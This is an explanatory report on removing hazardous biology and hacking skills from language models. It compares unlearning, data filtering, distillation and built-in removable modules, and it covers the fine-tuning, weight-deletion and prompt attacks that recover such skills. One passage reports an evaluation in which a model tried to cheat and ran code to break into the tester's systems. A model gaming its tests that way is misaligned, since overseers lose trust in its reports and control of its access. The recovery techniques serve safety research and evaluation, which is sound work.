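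These results all come from one fairly small model, and the attackers could see and change its weights. Users of a hosted model usually can't. Łucki and colleagues cite an experiment in which Doshi and Stickland recovered a moderate amount of knowledge from models treated with two unlearning methods, using only prompts. Unlearning may therefore still be of some use to a company that keeps its weights secure and doesn't offer fine-tuning.

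Deeb and Roger fine-tuned edited models on some of the facts the models were supposed to have lost, then tested them on others. The facts were independent, so knowing one should not have helped a model work out another. According to Łucki and colleagues, the facts left out of the fine-tuning also came back, for RMU and two other methods. Hu and colleagues found that brief training on harmless text from the same field could also reverse unlearning.

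These results are a problem for a company that offers fine-tuning, because a hospital might train the model on its own lecture notes in general biology and unintentionally restore the dangerous skill. Li and colleagues suggest unlearning last, which would solve this in principle, but the company would have to repeat the edit for every customer's version and check each time that it had worked. The edit could also remove the improvement in biology that the hospital had paid for.

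### Why the edits are shallow

One explanation is that an RMU model learns to detect hazardous text and then produce oversized activations in its later layers. Most of the weights that hold the hazardous knowledge may not change at all. If an attacker prevents the detection or cancels the oversized activations, the rest of the network works as before.

Łucki and colleagues' attacks fit this account well. They designed the optimised string to stop the model from recognising the subject, and it raised RMU's score from 29.9 to 53.9. Cancelling the directions along which the edit had shifted the activations fully restored the original score. Deleting 0.9 per cent of the weights was enough to bring back most of the knowledge that RMU had hidden. For NPO and refusal training, they had to delete more of the weights (2.0 and 2.4 per cent respectively) and recovered less knowledge.

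A switch would also explain what Deeb and Roger found. If the same switch blocks every hazardous fact, training on one fact weakens the switch for all of them. Harmless examples probably have the same effect because RMU also spoils the model's activations on ordinary virology, so training on related harmless material pushes the model towards undoing the edit.

Developers also want to keep their edits small, because a large edit would damage the rest of the model. RMU changes the weights of only three layers. Li and colleagues found that this was enough, and it also saves memory. But an attacker may need only a small change to reverse a small edit, which is a dilemma for any method that protects useful knowledge simply by limiting the size of the edit.

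Sondej and colleagues think the location of an edit matters more than its size. They recorded the activations of Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, as it read text about hazardous biology. They then used principal component analysis to rank directions by how much the activations varied along them. The top 50 directions also accounted for 36 per cent of the variation when the model read harmless text. When the researchers translated the leading directions into words, they got general terms such as "virus" and "RNA", and some of the most common words in English, such as "the" and "in". The directions associated with particular hazardous techniques ranked much lower.

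They then compared where different kinds of training change the model. Of the changes that fell within the directions they analysed, the first 50 directions contained 34 per cent of those made by a fine-tuning attacker and between 33 and 41 per cent of those made by four existing unlearning methods. Unlearning and relearning therefore altered much the same part of the model, which it also needs for ordinary English. This would explain both the damage and the easy recovery, and suggests that a developer could reduce both by making the edit elsewhere.

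Ronchetti attributes the overlap between harmful and harmless requests to their shared vocabulary and grammar. A method that doesn't separate the shared part from the hazardous part will change both.

### Methods designed to survive retraining

Several recent methods apply this idea by choosing more carefully which directions to edit. Sondej and Yang published one, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations, in 2025 and later developed RepSelect with Mahdi. The table compares three methods from 2026.

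| Method | Size of models | Retraining attack | Result | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepSelect, by Sondej and colleagues | 8 to 15.7 billion weights | Ten passes over related hazardous text | On Llama 3.1, the probability of the right biology answer rose only from 1.7 to 3.3 per cent | MMLU within 1–2 per cent of the original |
| Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning, by Ronchetti | 3 to 4 billion | 100 steps of fine-tuning | No recovery, but little had gone in the first place | MMLU down 0.9 points on the model attacked |
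| LOCUS, from *Where, What, and How to Forget* | 8 billion or fewer | A short period of retraining | Substantial recovery, but slower than with rival methods | About 95 per cent kept |

RepSelect has the best results. It first trains a small, temporary addition to the model on the forget set, so that the hazardous behaviour is fully active during the edit. It then computes the change that gradient ascent would make to the weights and finds the 512 most prominent directions in that change. It multiplies the change along each direction by λ_min/λ, where λ measures that direction's prominence and λ_min is the value for the least prominent of the 512. It does this twice, once on the input side of the weights and once on the output side, so a direction 20 times as prominent as the least prominent one keeps 1/400 of its change. RepSelect applies the remaining change in a single step and discards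 the temporary addition.

To compare the methods fairly, Sondej and colleagues allowed each one the same small amount of disruption, measured by how much the model's predictions changed on Wikipedia text. Under this limit, NPO and RMU hardly reduced Llama's hazardous biology knowledge. Their earlier near-chance scores apparently depended on disrupting the rest of the model more.

After the retraining attack, RepSelect's reduction in the probability of hazardous answers was 4 to 40 times that of the best rival, depending on the model and the subject. An attacker who knew how the method worked and targeted the same directions did worse than one who used plain fine-tuning. Prompts containing worked examples did not help the attacker either. With them, the Llama model edited with RepSelect scored 0.001 on hazardous biology, compared with 0.517 for the original model and 0.511 for one edited with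 NPO.

These impressive results directly address Deeb and Roger's challenge, because the attacker trained on some hazardous facts and failed to recover the others. But the test was narrow. Sondej and colleagues started from a version of WMDP without the questions that test skills and kept only the questions with short answers, which left 189 biology questions. They wrote three sentences stating the answer to each question and used all 567 sentences as the forget set. So they showed that a developer can durably suppress a list of known facts.

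The company with the biology model has no such list. It wants the model to lose a skill, including the parts nobody has thought to write down. RMU had a harder task in this respect, because Li and colleagues used scientific papers as the forget set and left out the questions. The RepSelect experiments don't show how well the method would do if the forget set covered only half of the dangerous facts and the test covered the rest.

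The attacks were also short. Sondej and colleagues ran 3,600 of them using 325 GPU-hours in total, or a little over five minutes each on a single GPU. At the $3 an hour assumed earlier, each attack cost less than 30 cents. Under the cost definition, this is good evidence of resistance up to a budget of about a tenth of a GPU-hour. An attacker with open weights could use several hundred times as much computing in a weekend.

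RepSelect was less effective at removing tendencies than knowledge. In a test of removing the tendency to encourage cruelty to animals, each word of such an answer was only 13 per cent less likely after the attack than in the original model. Sondej and colleagues point out that these reductions multiply, so a 50-word answer would be about a thousandth as likely as before. That figure applies only to one particular answer, though, and a person who wants harmful advice would accept many different wordings. The probability of getting any one of them may not have fallen by nearly as much.

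One version of Ronchetti's method trains the model by gradient ascent, but only along directions that harmless requests do not use. On Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, this reduced the share of hazardous requests that the model answered from 22.5 to 3.9 per cent, and the model still answered every matched harmless request. Yet its score on WMDP cybersecurity fell only from 49.32 to 48.01 per cent, so the training made the model refuse many more hazardous requests but removed little of its knowledge.

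The results for a model called SmolLM3 suggest how Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning works. The model answered nearly 99 per cent of hazardous requests before the edit and still refused almost none afterwards. Ronchetti concludes that the edit pushes a model towards refusals it has already learned, so it doesn't work on a model that has learned none. By the definitions used here, that makes the method a safeguard.

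After unlearning by ordinary gradient ascent, Qwen3.5-4B regained half of its lost score within 30 steps of fine-tuning, but with Ronchetti's constraint it regained nothing in 100 steps. However, the constrained edit in that experiment had lowered the score by only 1.2 points, or about 24 of 1,987 questions. It is hard to learn much about recovery from such a small loss, as Ronchetti acknowledges.

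The same method could remove more hazardous knowledge, but every one of Ronchetti's edits that removed a lot of it also removed a lot of general knowledge. On a model called Granite, the method lowered the cybersecurity score from 38.4 to 28.1 per cent, which is close to the score expected from guessing, and the MMLU score from 52.4 to 32.3. The milder edit described earlier lowered the cybersecurity score only to 31.5, but it still lowered the MMLU score by 11 points.

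LOCUS does better on this trade-off. It takes pairs of prompts on the same topic, one hazardous and one harmless, and swaps activations between them, one part of the network at a time. If the swap changes how well the model handles the hazardous prompt, that part probably matters for the hazardous skill. LOCUS then looks for the directions that distinguish the two kinds of prompt, and edits them only where they don't overlap with directions the model needs for general tasks.

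LOCUS lowered Qwen3-8B's average WMDP score from 62.1 to 38.9 per cent, while the model kept 95.8 per cent of its general performance. Gradient ascent reached a similar WMDP score but kept only 87.4 per cent. The model edited with LOCUS still kept more than a third of its original margin above chance, and lowering the score further reduced general performance more sharply. When LOCUS could change 1 per cent of the weights in the parts it had selected, the model scored 41.2 per cent and kept 96.1 per cent of its general performance. Raising the limit to 5 per cent lowered the score by another 2.4 points, but the model then kept only 91.8 per cent of its general performance.

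The hazardous skill seems to be concentrated in some components but not confined to them. In Qwen3-8B, a fifth of the components accounted for about 58 per cent of the measured effect, and the remainder was spread thinly across the others. This may be why LOCUS slows relearning but doesn't prevent it. Editing the most important components leaves many minor ones from which the skill can recover.

### The size of the models

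No experiment described here used a leading model. The largest model tested with a retraining attack was DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has 15.7 billion weights but uses only 2.4 billion of them for each word. Li and colleagues applied RMU to larger models, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B, but used only a model with 7 billion weights to test whether fine-tuning reverses it. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) reports lower WMDP biology and cybersecurity scores than RMU, with slightly better general knowledge, but its tests used Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B, a model from 2023.

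It isn't clear whether selective edits would work better or worse on a larger model. Different kinds of knowledge might be further apart in it, which would make a selective edit easier. But it would also contain more of the ordinary biology from which a missing fact can be inferred. Li and colleagues tried RMU on three models, and Yi-34B, which started with the best score in computer security, lost the most, 38 points. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but this result is not encouraging for a company whose model contains far more knowledge than Yi-34B.

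Lee and colleagues, who ran the experiment with Korean described earlier, doubt that any edit to a finished model can be robust. They recommend training a fresh model to copy the edited one, which Sondej and colleagues estimate would cost roughly as much as pretraining. Sondej and colleagues offer RepSelect as evidence that an edit can be enough. They appear to be right when the edit removes a short list of facts and only has to withstand a few minutes of retraining. Nobody has yet shown that an edit would last for a skill as broad as planning laboratory work in a model as capable as the company's.

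## Retraining without the dangerous material

A model that never read the hazardous material has no hidden skill for an attacker to recover. For this reason, the cost definition of removal compares an edited model with one that never learned the skill, and Lee and colleagues treat such a model, which they call an oracle, as the gold standard for unlearning. The company with the biology model could try to build its own oracle by removing the dangerous biology from its training data and training a new model on the rest.

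The new model could still learn from any dangerous material left in its training data. Lee and colleagues' oracle learned no Korean, because Korean text is easy to tell from English and so easy to leave out. Dangerous biology is much harder to tell from harmless biology, and a developer has to look for it among hundreds of millions of documents.

### How a filter works

O'Brien and colleagues described a full filter in *Deep Ignorance*, the 2025 study whose models lacked hazardous knowledge but could use it when it appeared in the prompt. They had a language model list the key terms in the 24,453 documents in WMDP's forget set for biology. A simple program then searched every training document for those terms. About 92 per cent of the training documents passed this search and were kept without further checks.

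A keyword search can't distinguish a method for making a virus more contagious from a news report about influenza. A classifier, in this case a small language model trained to sort text, therefore estimates how likely each flagged document is to be hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on about 198,000 labelled examples of hazardous biology, ordinary biology and general text. The developer picks a threshold, removes every document that scores above it and trains the new model on the rest.

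Filtering is cheap compared with training. It took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, which would cost roughly $8,600 at the $3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, and the classifier used less than 1 per cent of the computing that went into training the model. The loss of harmless text is a bigger problem. According to *Beyond Data Filtering*, the classifier finds 98 per cent of the hazardous documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flags are hazardous. A higher threshold for flagging documents would save more harmless text but let more hazardous text through.

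### What the filtered models could and couldn't do

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search had caught, which was 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.4 per cent in a shorter final phase on more specialised text. For a milder version, they used the classifier in the final phase and removed only 5 per cent of that phase's documents.

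Before testing the models, the researchers found a flaw in the WMDP benchmark: always picking the longest answer gets 46 per cent of the biology questions right, far more than guessing would. So they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a separate test that scored each possible answer without showing the model the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on this test, but matched the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

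The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by training them on WMDP's forget set for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The models improved but stayed well below the unfiltered one. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. Training on Wikipedia text didn't supply the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text much as RMU does. The Wikipedia result matters to a company whose customers fine-tune its model for innocent reasons.

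An attacker with a copy of the weights can run 10,000 training steps cheaply. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such run costs about $50 and conclude that reversing the filter would cost less than $100. This slightly underrates the filter, since the models in *Deep Ignorance* hadn't fully caught up by the end of training, but a few more runs would still be inexpensive. O'Brien and colleagues expect the main obstacle to be getting good training data, and point out that WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make. But that money paid experts to write exam questions, and an attacker could train on existing scientific papers instead.

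An attacker may be able to supply the missing material in the prompt instead of training the model on it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. A filter alone might therefore not have stopped the outside biologists, who had given the company's model a search tool.

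O'Brien (2026), the study's lead author, later wrote on LessWrong that the paper had probably been too optimistic. In 2025 the team had reasoned that a model with a search tool adds little, because a person could run the same search. By autumn 2026 O'Brien, who can write code without AI, was getting much more done by using many AI agents, and no longer trusted that argument. O'Brien now thinks filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models.

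### What developers have tried

Anthropic tested filtering on its own models in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on data filtered to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, removing a third of the margin above chance, with no significant loss in general knowledge, code or prose. The unfiltered model knew very little about the subject, so the result is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a model that can outperform experts. They also didn't test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge.

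Chen and colleagues' most useful finding may be that the classifier that did best on their test documents didn't improve their filter. That classifier was a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written instructions. When they added it as a second check on the documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the trained model's score on the hazardous questions rose slightly. They suspect that the test documents, which a language model had written, didn't resemble real training data. A developer therefore has to train a model on the filtered data to be sure how good a filter is.

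Other companies disclose less. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, called these companies "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. The same article quotes OpenAI as saying that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the data for its open-weight model. Filtering was still uneven more than a year later. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a filter for personal data and sexual content and leaves detecting individual harms to future work.

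### Whether filtering works better in larger models

Nobody outside the AI companies has trained a leading model on filtered data and published the results, so the best evidence comes from trends across smaller models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. These were too small to have dangerous skills, so they tried instead to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

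Researchers filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents, because a harmless document can contain a few hazardous sentences and a model can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from phrases quoted in English web pages. For each flagged token, the training program either ignored the model's prediction of that token or replaced the token with a blank. On medical text, the largest model trained with token filtering did only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with one seven-thousandth of the computing. For document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect in larger models.

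*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend in models with up to 5 billion weights. A small model that has read no virology can still predict much of a virology paper from its general knowledge of English. A large model learns more from virology text, so it loses more when that text is removed. The larger filtered models also resisted retraining better, but the attack used only half a million tokens at every model size, while the attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 600 times as many.

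Maiwald and colleagues measured the full cost of recovery in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights. The larger the model, the more the filter reduced its performance on viral proteins, and the more computing it took to restore that performance using the removed sequences. Yet restoring the largest model cost only $47 to $79. Protein models are very different from chatbots, but the result shows that filtering can become more effective and harder to reverse with every increase in size tested, while almost anyone could still afford to reverse it.

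### Distilling an unlearned model

Lee and colleagues offer a way to get much of the benefit of retraining without sorting the data. The developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method to the old model, then trains a new network to copy its outputs, a process called distillation. The new network, or student, starts from random weights and is trained on ordinary text to match the probabilities that the old model, or teacher, gives for each next word.

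On hazardous text, the teacher's probabilities are useless, and the student learns to reproduce them. The teacher's weights may still contain the skill, but the student doesn't receive them, and training it to match the teacher's outputs doesn't reward it for developing the skill. In Lee and colleagues' tests, some students relearned the unwanted skill almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The developer had to label less than 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data to carry out the unlearning, whereas filtering requires judging every document.

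The student also copies the teacher's faults. After RMU, a teacher that was supposed to lose multiplication and division still solved 6.8 per cent of those problems, and it solved only 62 per cent of addition and subtraction problems. Another method, which trains the model to spread its guesses evenly on the unwanted material, produced a teacher that solved 1.3 per cent and 80 per cent respectively, and that teacher's student was much harder to retrain.

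Training a student from nothing is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a compromise called UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. It starts the student from a damaged copy of the teacher:

student's weights = (1 − α) × teacher's weights + α × β × N

Here N is a set of random numbers like those a new network starts with, α sets how much of the teacher to destroy, and β sets the strength of the noise. If α is 0, the student is an exact copy of the teacher. If α and β are both 1, it is a new random network. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, a teacher weight of 0.8 and a random number of −0.3 give a student weight of 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.06 × 0.3, or about 0.30. This damages both the visible and the hidden skills, but the distillation that follows repairs only the visible ones.

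More damage gave more protection and took longer to repair. For Korean, an α of 0.2 made relearning noticeably slower, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as hard to reverse as retraining on perfectly filtered data and took 60 to 80 per cent as much computing. However, Lee and colleagues measured computing by the number of training steps, which leaves out the computing the teacher uses to process the text in each step. Running a model takes roughly a third as much computing as training it on the same text, so including the teacher would bring the total to between 80 and 107 per cent and remove at least half of the saving, possibly all of it.

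UNDO also gave weaker results on a real model, Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion weights. Lee and colleagues used it to remove the knowledge that WMDP tests. The model resisted retraining better than it did after unlearning alone, but its MMLU score fell by 4.88 per cent on average, and rival methods achieved a similar balance between safety and usefulness. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the short repair, which used only 0.015 per cent as much text as the model's original pretraining. A company with more computing power could repair the model for longer, but the cost would be closer to that of training a new one.

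### Building a removable part in advance

A developer that expects trouble can prepare for it during the original training run. Cloud and colleagues introduced one way to do this in *Gradient Routing* (2024). The developer reserves a small share of the weights for a hazardous subject and controls which weights each piece of text can change. *Beyond Data Filtering*, from December 2025, improves on the method with three rules:

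| Text | What happens in training |
|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | Only the reserved weights change |
| Labelled harmless | The reserved weights are off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them |
| Unlabelled | All the weights can change |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The researchers tested this on a 254-million-weight model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. After the deletion, the model needed 350 steps of further training to relearn biology, as many as a model trained on strictly filtered data, while a model treated with RMU needed 50. The method made training 5 to 6 per cent less efficient.

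This method handles incorrectly labelled text better than a filter does. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, unlabelled hazardous text mostly changes those weights too. In an experiment with English and Spanish stories, the researchers left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled text. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it. The method leaked less in larger models, though the largest in this experiment had only 64 million weights.

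Roland and colleagues scaled the idea up to a model with 5 billion weights by adding a separate module for each sensitive subject. Their smaller version, with 800 million weights, had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. One training run did nearly as well as five separate runs on differently filtered data. With such a model, the company could have switched on the virology module for a hospital and left it off for the public. But it would have had to decide before training that virology needed its own module, and it learned of the danger five months after release.

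Jin and colleagues try to get round this by moving the knowledge after pretraining. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few for each token. REX adds eight experts to each layer, trains them on hazardous text while the original experts train on general text, and then removes the new experts. It finishes with a light round of RMU. On Qwen3.5, a model with 35 billion weights, the full procedure lowered the WMDP biology score from 83.2 to 32.4 per cent and the MMLU score from 82.4 to 77.2.

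After another 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, the biology score was 42.8 per cent, compared with 78.3 for a model treated with RMU alone. This comparison makes REX look better than it should, because Jin and colleagues put the hazardous experts back before the fine-tuning, to absorb any hazardous knowledge, and removed them again afterwards. That procedure is sensible for a developer, but someone who downloads the finished model has no such experts and would train the remaining weights directly. Much of the reduction in score also comes from the final round of RMU. On another model, Intern-S2, removing the experts lowered the score only from 79.4 to 64.3 per cent, and RMU then lowered it to 29.6. Fine-tuning raised it again to 55.

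### What it would cost the company

Suppose the company used 50,000 chips for 90 days, which is within the range that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for pretraining a leading model. That is 108 million GPU-hours, or $324 million at $3 each. The table applies the figures from the experiments to a training run of this size. Its estimate for unlearning multiplies RepSelect's upper figure, 20 minutes on one chip, by 1,000 to allow for a much larger model.

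| Route | Computing | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearn | About 330 GPU-hours | $1,000 | Hours |
| Unlearn, then distil with UNDO | 80–107 per cent of a full training run | $260–350 million | 72–96 days |
| Filter the data and retrain | A full run, plus 0.8 per cent for the classifier | $327 million | 90 days, plus filtering |
| Delete a part built in beforehand | 5–6 per cent more in the original run | $16–19 million, paid before release | Minutes |

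These rough estimates leave out staff, fine-tuning and safety tests, but retraining costs about 300,000 times as much as unlearning, and no plausible change to the assumptions would close that gap. The company may find the delay harder to accept than the cost. For at least three months, it would have to block the dangerous requests, restrict access or suspend the model. It might then discover that the filter had missed something important and have to start again.

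If the company is about to train a successor anyway, adding the classifier to that run would cost about $2.7 million. Filtering the next model's training data is therefore far cheaper than retraining the current model on filtered data.

### What a filter can't take out

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. But the company hopes to remove one narrow skill and keep the broad field that hospitals pay for. If it filtered out all of virology, it could be fairly confident that the skill was gone, but it would have little left to sell to infectious-disease wards.

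O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts that appear in only a few documents. Removing toxic text, by contrast, doesn't reliably make a model less toxic, and other researchers have found that it can make some attacks easier. A model may need to recognise bad behaviour to avoid it. Rathi and Radford tested whether filtering out knowledge causes the same problem and found that it didn't. Their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered ones did.

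Filtering out hacking manuals would achieve little, because a model learns most of the skill from ordinary programming data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists separating offensive hacking from defensive security as an unsolved problem for filtering. It also leaves open whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filters, and whether dangerous skills can emerge from data that a filter correctly let through. Roland and colleagues accept that it may be impossible, by any method, to cleanly separate a harmful skill from a useful one that overlaps heavily with it.

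A recent attempt gives little reason for optimism. The Chinese developer Moonshot filtered training data to limit the hacking ability of a new Kimi model, but a commenter on O'Brien's post called the results on the company's private tests "pretty weak".

Even after a successful retraining, the old weights still exist, including any copies that people have downloaded. A company that hosts its model could delete the old weights, but it has reason to keep them because UNDO requires the old model as a teacher and vetted researchers may still want the full version. As long as the company keeps them, it has to guard them as carefully as it did before the retraining.

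## Confirming that a capability is gone

Whether the company edits its biology model or trains a new one, it can't prove by testing that the dangerous skill is gone. The outside biologists needed only one successful session to prove that the original model had the skill, but even a thousand failed sessions would show only that these testers, with this much effort, didn't find a way to get the model to use it.

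Under the cost definition of removal, every test result is a lower bound on the capability someone could recover for a given amount of money, because a more skilful tester might have got a higher score on the same budget. The company needs an upper bound, which testing alone never provides.

Even a model's success on a test needs checking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a hacking test that a set-up mistake had made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. If it had found the answer there, a careless tester might have credited it with solving the original problem.

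### What 300 failures show

Suppose testers send the edited model 300 requests for dangerous help and get nothing useful. If each request has the same chance of success, p, independently of the others, the chance of 300 failures is

(1 − p)^300

If a model's true success rate is p, the chance that it fails 300 independent trials in a row is (1 − p)^300. This equals 5 per cent when p is 0.00994, or about 1 per cent. If the true success rate were any higher, the testers would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing only failures, so statisticians call 1 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate. When every trial fails, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately this bound.

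A bound of 1 per cent still allows up to 10,000 successes in a million requests, and the company's model has millions of users. To lower the bound to one in a million, the testers would need about 3 million failures in a row. If an expert took half an hour to judge each answer, judging them all would take 1.5 million hours, or about 750 years for one person working full time.

An attacker can also make more attempts than a tester. If 0.1 per cent of requests succeed, a test of 300 requests has a 74 per cent chance of finding no successes. Someone who automates 3,000 requests has a 95 per cent chance of at least one, although a novice might not recognise it among the failures.

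The calculation holds only for requests like those in the test. Three hundred rewordings of one question are also closer to one trial than to 300, because they will probably all fail for the same reason. The choice of requests can change the measured rate about tenfold. In Ronchetti's experiments, an edited Qwen3.5-4B complied with 1.5 per cent of hazardous requests when asked directly, but with 15.8 per cent when a legitimate scientific example came before the request.

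Attackers search for requests that work rather than picking them at random, and testers can't check every possible request first. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that there are far more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe.

### Question sets and expert testers

A set of questions such as WMDP is cheap to run and gives different testers comparable results, but it can miss a small amount of remaining knowledge. On the 1,273 biology questions, a model that guesses at random will usually score between 22.6 and 27.4 per cent. A model that knows 38 of the answers, which might be the ones that matter, and guesses the rest will score about 27.2 per cent on average. Testers can't reliably tell from that score whether the model knows anything.

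Expert red-teamers, who try to draw out dangerous behaviour as an attacker would, can follow up a promising reply and connect the model to tools, so they are the most likely to find what the outside biologists found. But their results depend heavily on how long they work. According to a UK government announcement from December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI's red-teamers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in the next. They could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. A team that stopped after an hour might have wrongly concluded that the newer models were secure.

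### Fine-tuning as a test

Che and colleagues argue that testers should leave a safety margin, as engineers do when they design buildings to bear several times the expected load. They say testers should attack a model's weights and activations directly, which they call model tampering, even when ordinary users will only write prompts.

They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights, and saved versions at different stages, which gave them 65 models. They then tried to recover the hazardous biology knowledge with five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks. The table gives WMDP biology scores, in per cent, for the original model and four of the methods.

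| Model | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |

With representation rerouting, the best of five prompt attacks raised the score by two points, but tampering raised it by 40. A tester who used only prompts would have thought the method nearly perfect. TAR, which was designed to resist tampering, withstood it much better but left the model barely able to write, with a conversation rating of 1.2 out of 10, compared with 7.8 for the original.

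The fine-tuning attacks were small, each using at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points. As in Łucki and colleagues' experiments, most of the knowledge must have survived the edit.

These results matter for open-weight models and for companies that let customers fine-tune. More surprisingly, Che and colleagues found that tampering tests are also informative about hosted models whose users can only write prompts. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much capability as the best prompt attack. AISI then supplied a private prompt attack that the researchers who built the edited models had never seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. So if a serious fine-tuning attack fails, prompts will probably fail too.

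This is the closest we can get to an upper bound through testing, but it isn't a strict one, because prompts did better on a few models. All 65 models also came from the same original, and Che and colleagues acknowledge that other models may behave differently.

A failed fine-tuning attack is also weak evidence that a capability is gone if the attack itself was weak. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) developed a method that unlearns the forget set in stages, so that relearning one part doesn't automatically restore the rest. It resisted the usual attack, fine-tuning on quiz questions, fairly well, but that test overstated its robustness. When they fine-tuned on raw text instead, scores on the supposedly forgotten material were 6 to 10 per cent higher on average. With standard RMU, the difference was about 5 per cent.

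A shared set of attacks makes it harder for a developer to pass by choosing a weak attack. *TamperBench* (2026) collects tampering attacks and defences in one toolkit and measures a model's general ability as well as its harmfulness. Measuring general ability would have exposed TAR's weakness. But a developer could also train a model to withstand only the attacks in a public toolkit, so an auditor should keep some attacks private, as AISI did.

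### Looking inside, and comparing with an ignorant model

A tester who has the weights can also look for the knowledge in the activations, the numbers computed inside the network, by training a simple classifier, or probe, to predict the right answer from them. If the probe succeeds on questions it wasn't trained on, the model still has the information in some form. A probe can also fail because the information is in a form it can't read. Li and colleagues' probes found almost nothing in models edited with RMU, although other attacks later recovered the knowledge.

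Fine-tuning can also mislead in the opposite direction, because enough of it will teach the skill to any model. The tester needs to know how fast a model that never had the skill would learn it. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with image classifiers. After unlearning, the models recognised about 50 per cent of the images they were supposed to have forgotten. After fine-tuning only on other images, they recognised nearly 100 per cent. A model that had never trained on the forgotten images stayed at 50 per cent after the same fine-tuning, so the difference must have come from what the edited models had kept.

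This comparison applies the cost definition directly, and it is the most convincing test available. But a comparison model for a leading system would cost as much as retraining, and a company that had built one could offer it to customers instead. An auditor would therefore have to use a small-scale version. The company could train two small models by its usual recipe, one with the hazardous material and one without, edit the first, and compare how fast each learned. The auditor would then have to assume that the result also holds for a much larger model.

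Siddiqui and colleagues also found two measurements that predicted how well a model would resist relearning. The first was the distance between its old and new weights, and the second was whether models on a straight line between the two sets of weights still worked well. Neither measurement requires a comparison model, but so far the evidence comes from image classifiers.

### Why the weights can't prove deletion

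Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that an auditor can't tell from a model's final weights whether material has been deleted, because a developer can reach the same weights with or without training on it.

Their argument starts from how training works. At each step, the computer takes a small batch of examples, calculates a weight change for each, and adjusts the weights by the average. Different examples can produce the same change. Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and predicts y by multiplying x by w. With a standard measure of error, an example changes the weight in proportion to (wx − y)x. If w is 2, the example x = 1, y = 1 gives (2 − 1) × 1 = 1, and the example x = 2, y = 3.5 gives (4 − 3.5) × 2 = 1. Both produce the same new weight, so nobody can tell from the weight which example the developer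 used.

Thudi and colleagues compare training to building a Lego castle with bricks borrowed from friends. If two friends lent identical bricks and one wants theirs back, the builder can return the other friend's spare and leave the castle alone. By the usual definition, data has been unlearned if training without it could have produced the same weights, so a developer in the builder's position has unlearned the data without doing anything.

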